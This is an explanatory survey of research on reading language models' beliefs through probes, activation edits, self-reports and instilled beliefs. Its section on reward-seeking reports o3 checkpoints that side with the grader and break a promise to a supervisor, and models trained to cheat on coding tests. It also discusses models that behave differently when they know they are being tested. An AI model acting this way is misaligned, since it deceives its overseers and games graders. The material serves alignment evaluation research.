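In the repeated games, the models favoured whichever action the prompt listed first, even when the other was better given their beliefs about the opponent. An observer who always listed the actions in the same order could mistake this bias for a belief about the opponent.

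## Comparing behaviour with internal states in language models

Anyone with a language model's weights can record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. Researchers have also looked for beliefs in animals' neural activity, but with a model they can record every activation, edit the activations and see what changes. To test whether they can learn more from activations than from behaviour, they need cases where they know the right answer, either because a game or story determines it or because they put the belief in the model themselves.

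### How a probe reads a belief

The standard tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The researcher collects the activations $x$ for many labelled prompts and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

close to 1 when the label is "true" and close to 0 when it is "false". Suppose the activations were just two numbers, and training gave $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$. Activations of $(1.5, 1)$ would then give 0.88, and $(0.5, 2)$ would give 0.27. The weights also define a direction for edits, because adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations raises $\hat y$.

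Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* to test whether a model tracks what a story character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story came with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and two labels, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether Noor would think so.

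They trained separate probes on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, as we would expect for a head that encodes only the truth. With equal numbers of each version, a probe on such a head would be right half the time, because it would be right about Noor only when she saw the swap. But probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted her belief with over 80% accuracy.

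Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the best heads in the direction that represented "the character believes this, and it is false". The model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while pushing in a random direction left it at 0.33. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 0.95 to 0.85, partly because more answers were in an unusable format. Still, the share of stories in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 0.31 to 0.58.

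Here the model was the observer and Noor held the belief. Later studies have tried to read the beliefs that a model itself acts on.

### Probes, reports and choices in the same model

Sobotka and colleagues, who found that models lost track of their beliefs in poker and The Chameleon, also trained probes to predict five hidden facts about the games, such as an opponent's card. They compared the probes' predictions with the model's answers when asked for the same facts. The probes were more accurate for four of the five. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder readout that compared the model's activations with its representation of each word.

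A probe can mislead by doing the inference itself. If the activations only recorded the moves so far, a probe could still learn to work out the answer from them. Sobotka and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the game information in the prompt. It performed nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent has played each action. It was near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium (the strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating), so the model had evidently done part of the inference in those cases.

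Even so, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled games and the model had no such training for its reports. Training a probe on the truth also teaches it to extract the most accurate information available, whether or not the model uses that information, as with the robot that stored three sensor readings but acted only on the latest.

Pushing the models' activations toward a particular belief changed their actions only weakly, and choosing the best action given the beliefs decoded by probes would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. An observer who assumed that the models planned rationally would therefore often have inferred different beliefs from the ones the probes found.

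*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mismatch in gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a text maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, making 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. The researchers used probes to estimate its belief state over the 142 possible situations, then inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation it could move to.

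One approach splits the expected loss from each action into two parts. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the door is to the left, and a step toward the door is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0. Going left has an expected value of 0.8, and going right 0.2. If the model goes right, the "belief-action gap" is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. Knowing where the door was would raise the best expected value from 0.8 to 1, so the remaining 0.2 of the loss is due to uncertainty.

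The table compares the action the model chose after reasoning in writing with the one it chose when forced to answer immediately. The last two columns cover situations outside the probes' training data.

| Average loss | All decisions, at once | All decisions, after reasoning | New situations, at once | New situations, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
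| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Reasoning made the model's actions match its decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs became less precise. The probes placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8% afterwards. The model may not have lost this information, since the later probes read only the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reasoning, and the model could have stored its position elsewhere.

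The gap also depends on the inferred values, which correctly predicted the model's next move only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If these values were wrong, the model's actions would look inconsistent with its beliefs even if they weren't. True beliefs are also easy to form in this maze, because the prompt shows all of it at every step.

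Three cases don't depend on the inferred values. In each, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that direction as blocked when asked separately. An observer who saw only the move would have concluded that the model thought the way was clear.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to choose an action. The probability of the action it would eventually take rose from 0.35 near the start to 0.92 in the last quarter, and its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When they pasted in reasoning from another decision, the forced action followed the pasted text. Their edits to the activations during reasoning had much less effect. The information that is easiest to read with a probe may therefore not control the action.

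### Do readouts help an observer who already has the behaviour?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave observers a model's behaviour and tested whether tools that read its activations improved their predictions. They collected thousands of odd behaviours and identified their causes by experiment. For example, when Gemma 3 27B was shown a short function called randomNum(max, min), it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. In effect, the original names had given it a false belief about the code.

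The observer, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original exchange and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to judge whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some observers could also use one of three tools, which answered questions about activations, described them in ordinary language, or broke them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, and they didn't help observers from two other model families either.

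The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but not the link between them. Descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An observer who reads that the model is representing "maximum" and "a range of numbers" learns little that the exchange didn't already show.

The same kinds of tools help when researchers have planted something in a model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses models trained to keep a known secret, and tests both methods that only exchange text with the model and methods that read its activations. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a hidden word stands out because it can be active just as the model begins its reply, even though it appears nowhere in the prompt. With the misread function, everything relevant is already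 in the prompt. Success with planted secrets may therefore be weak evidence that these tools can reveal beliefs a model forms in the ordinary way.

The observers could only read activations, because editing them or the prompt would have been close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to methods that edit activations or prompts. It also covers only three tools, and others might recover the link that these did not.

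### Does a model know more about itself than an observer can learn?

ToMnet and the pedestrian models learned from belief labels. A language model's own reports are the obvious source of such labels, but they add information only if the model has "privileged access", meaning information about itself that an outsider could not get from its behaviour.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, then compared the two on new kinds of task. Neither model could write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers also mention a similar comparison from 2022, about whether models know which questions they can answer, which had mixed but generally positive results.

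| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on another model's answers, without giving it any information about its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

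One suggested explanation is that the model silently works out its reply and then reads off the second character. This would explain why it failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story it would write. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o when predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

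*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. Models differ in their training data and in how they learn, so a model could predict itself best without introspecting, just because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. A fairer test would compare it with a model that has nearly identical knowledge. This test found no sign of privileged access in models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. However, these models were not trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training.

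Later studies disagree on whether models explain or predict themselves better than other models do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that trained models explain their own internal workings better than other models do, even more capable ones, but also that explanations improve the more similar the explaining model is to the one it explains. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanation of an answer helped observers predict the model's behaviour better than other models' explanations did, in every model family. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds no consistent advantage for self-explanation when Llama and Qwen models explain themselves and each other. Karvonen and colleagues found none for self-prediction either when they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change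 each model's behaviour. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence as mixed.

Some tests that seem to require introspection can be done without it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines one in which the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The test's designers had measured from the activations whether the learned belief or the prompt's claim was stronger, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier using only the models' representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any processing in context. It scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Since the words alone were enough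 to do at least as well as the models did, the models' success is no evidence that they read their own beliefs.

Singh and colleagues also reconsidered experiments in which researchers add a concept's pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Claude models sometimes did, and could name the concept. When Singh and colleagues used only the prompt to push four other models toward a concept, the models often reported that someone had altered their activations. They may have detected only that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models in the self-prediction experiments predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but not that this shows any awareness of how they process information.

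*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate reports alone can rarely establish introspection, and that researchers need evidence that the report and the state it describes share a cause inside the model. A model's account of its beliefs is therefore no substitute for examining its internal states.

### Instilling beliefs to find out what a model wants

Researchers can also use their access to a model to give it a belief. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether a model seeks reward. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model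 behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers and users want.

Knowing what a model believes leaves one fewer unknown when we interpret its choices. In the betting example, an observer who knew how likely the woman thought it was to rain could have worked out from her bets how much more a dollar was worth to her if it rained. Similarly, if we know what a model thinks each party wants, we can infer from its choices which party it serves.

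Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer loops. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model had behaved, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because the model might not have believed them, and because models may act differently when they think they are being tested.

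A simple formula shows why the documents have to describe two opposed preferences. Let $G$ be 1 if the model thinks the grader prefers comprehensions and $-1$ if it thinks the grader prefers loops, and let $U$ be the same for users. Suppose the log-odds that the model writes a comprehension are

$$h + gG + uU,$$

where $h$ is its habit, and $g$ and $u$ are how much it cares about the grader and the users. If the documents mention only the grader, the model may assume that users agree, so $U=G$. The two copies then differ by $2(g+u)$, which can be large even if the model cares only about users. With opposed preferences they differ by $2(g-u)$, which is positive only if the grader matters more. The habit cancels out in both cases.

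This problem arose in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law and started writing comprehensions.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its goal least well, and the original model already favoured the grader.

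They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. When the grader conflicted with any other party, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. Conflicts between the other parties changed the models' choices much less, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better.

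Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
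|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. An observer who saw the late checkpoint only in the second condition would have thought it was more honest than the early one.

The method also gave sensible results on models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

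Højmark and colleagues know what the documents said, but they can't be sure the model believed it. Their models often recalled the documents when asked directly but not while working on a task, so a small shift in behaviour could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't recall the belief during the task. A probe for the instilled belief could help distinguish these explanations. The documents about one party may also have been more convincing than those about the other. The method also isn't designed to show whether a model that serves the grader wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

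### What behaviour can't settle, and whether readouts can

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats the general problem as one of identifiability. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about a model's aims, and let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability of seeing the results $D$ in a set of tests if $\theta$ is true. If

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible } D,$$

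then no result can favour either hypothesis, though the two may predict very different behaviour outside the tests. Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they started, as with the two world models of the medical AI. Any finite set of tests leaves some situations out. If a model can also tell when someone is testing it, adding more tests of the same kind may not help.

Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests necessary because they can reveal failures and show how a model behaves in the situations they cover. To learn more than this, Santos-Grueiro argues, evaluators would need information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, such as internal signals. Højmark and colleagues instead instil opposed beliefs to create a test in which the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

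Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that readouts of internal states can identify beliefs on their own. They point out that a probe might find something that only resembles a belief, such as what philosophers call acceptance. A treasurer may draw up a budget as if a grant won't arrive, though she thinks it probably will. She accepts that there will be no grant, and this guides her plans just as a belief would. We could tell the two apart by changing the stakes. If nothing depended on her answer, she would say the grant will probably come. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, and a probe trained on "true" and "false" labels doesn't test for either.

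The choice of labels can also leave it unclear what a probe detects. A probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two coincide in most training examples. Friedman and Duede also describe probes trained on positive statements that failed on negative ones. Two interpretations of what a probe detects can thus agree on every labelled example and differ elsewhere, so Santos-Grueiro's problem applies to probes as well as to behaviour.

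Friedman and Duede's remedy is to observe behaviour across many contexts, varying the evidence, the stakes, the tools available and the conversation so far. They still see a role for internal methods, which they explain with a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover flight, but someone who has watched birds fly can usefully ask what feathers contribute. They also accept that conclusions from one context may not hold in another, so Santos-Grueiro's result applies to their approach too.

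By their standard, a readout is better evidence of a belief if it is connected to behaviour in many settings. The maze readouts of Okcu and colleagues are weak evidence by this measure, because editing the activations gave little control over the model's moves. Zhu and colleagues have a somewhat stronger case, because the direction they found with questions about what characters believe also worked on other kinds of question about false beliefs. Accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.40 when the model had to predict a character's action, and from 0.22 to 0.38 when it had to infer a belief from an action. In the second case, however, accuracy on true beliefs fell from 0.91 to 0.73, so part of the edit's effect may have been to make the model treat characters as mistaken too often.
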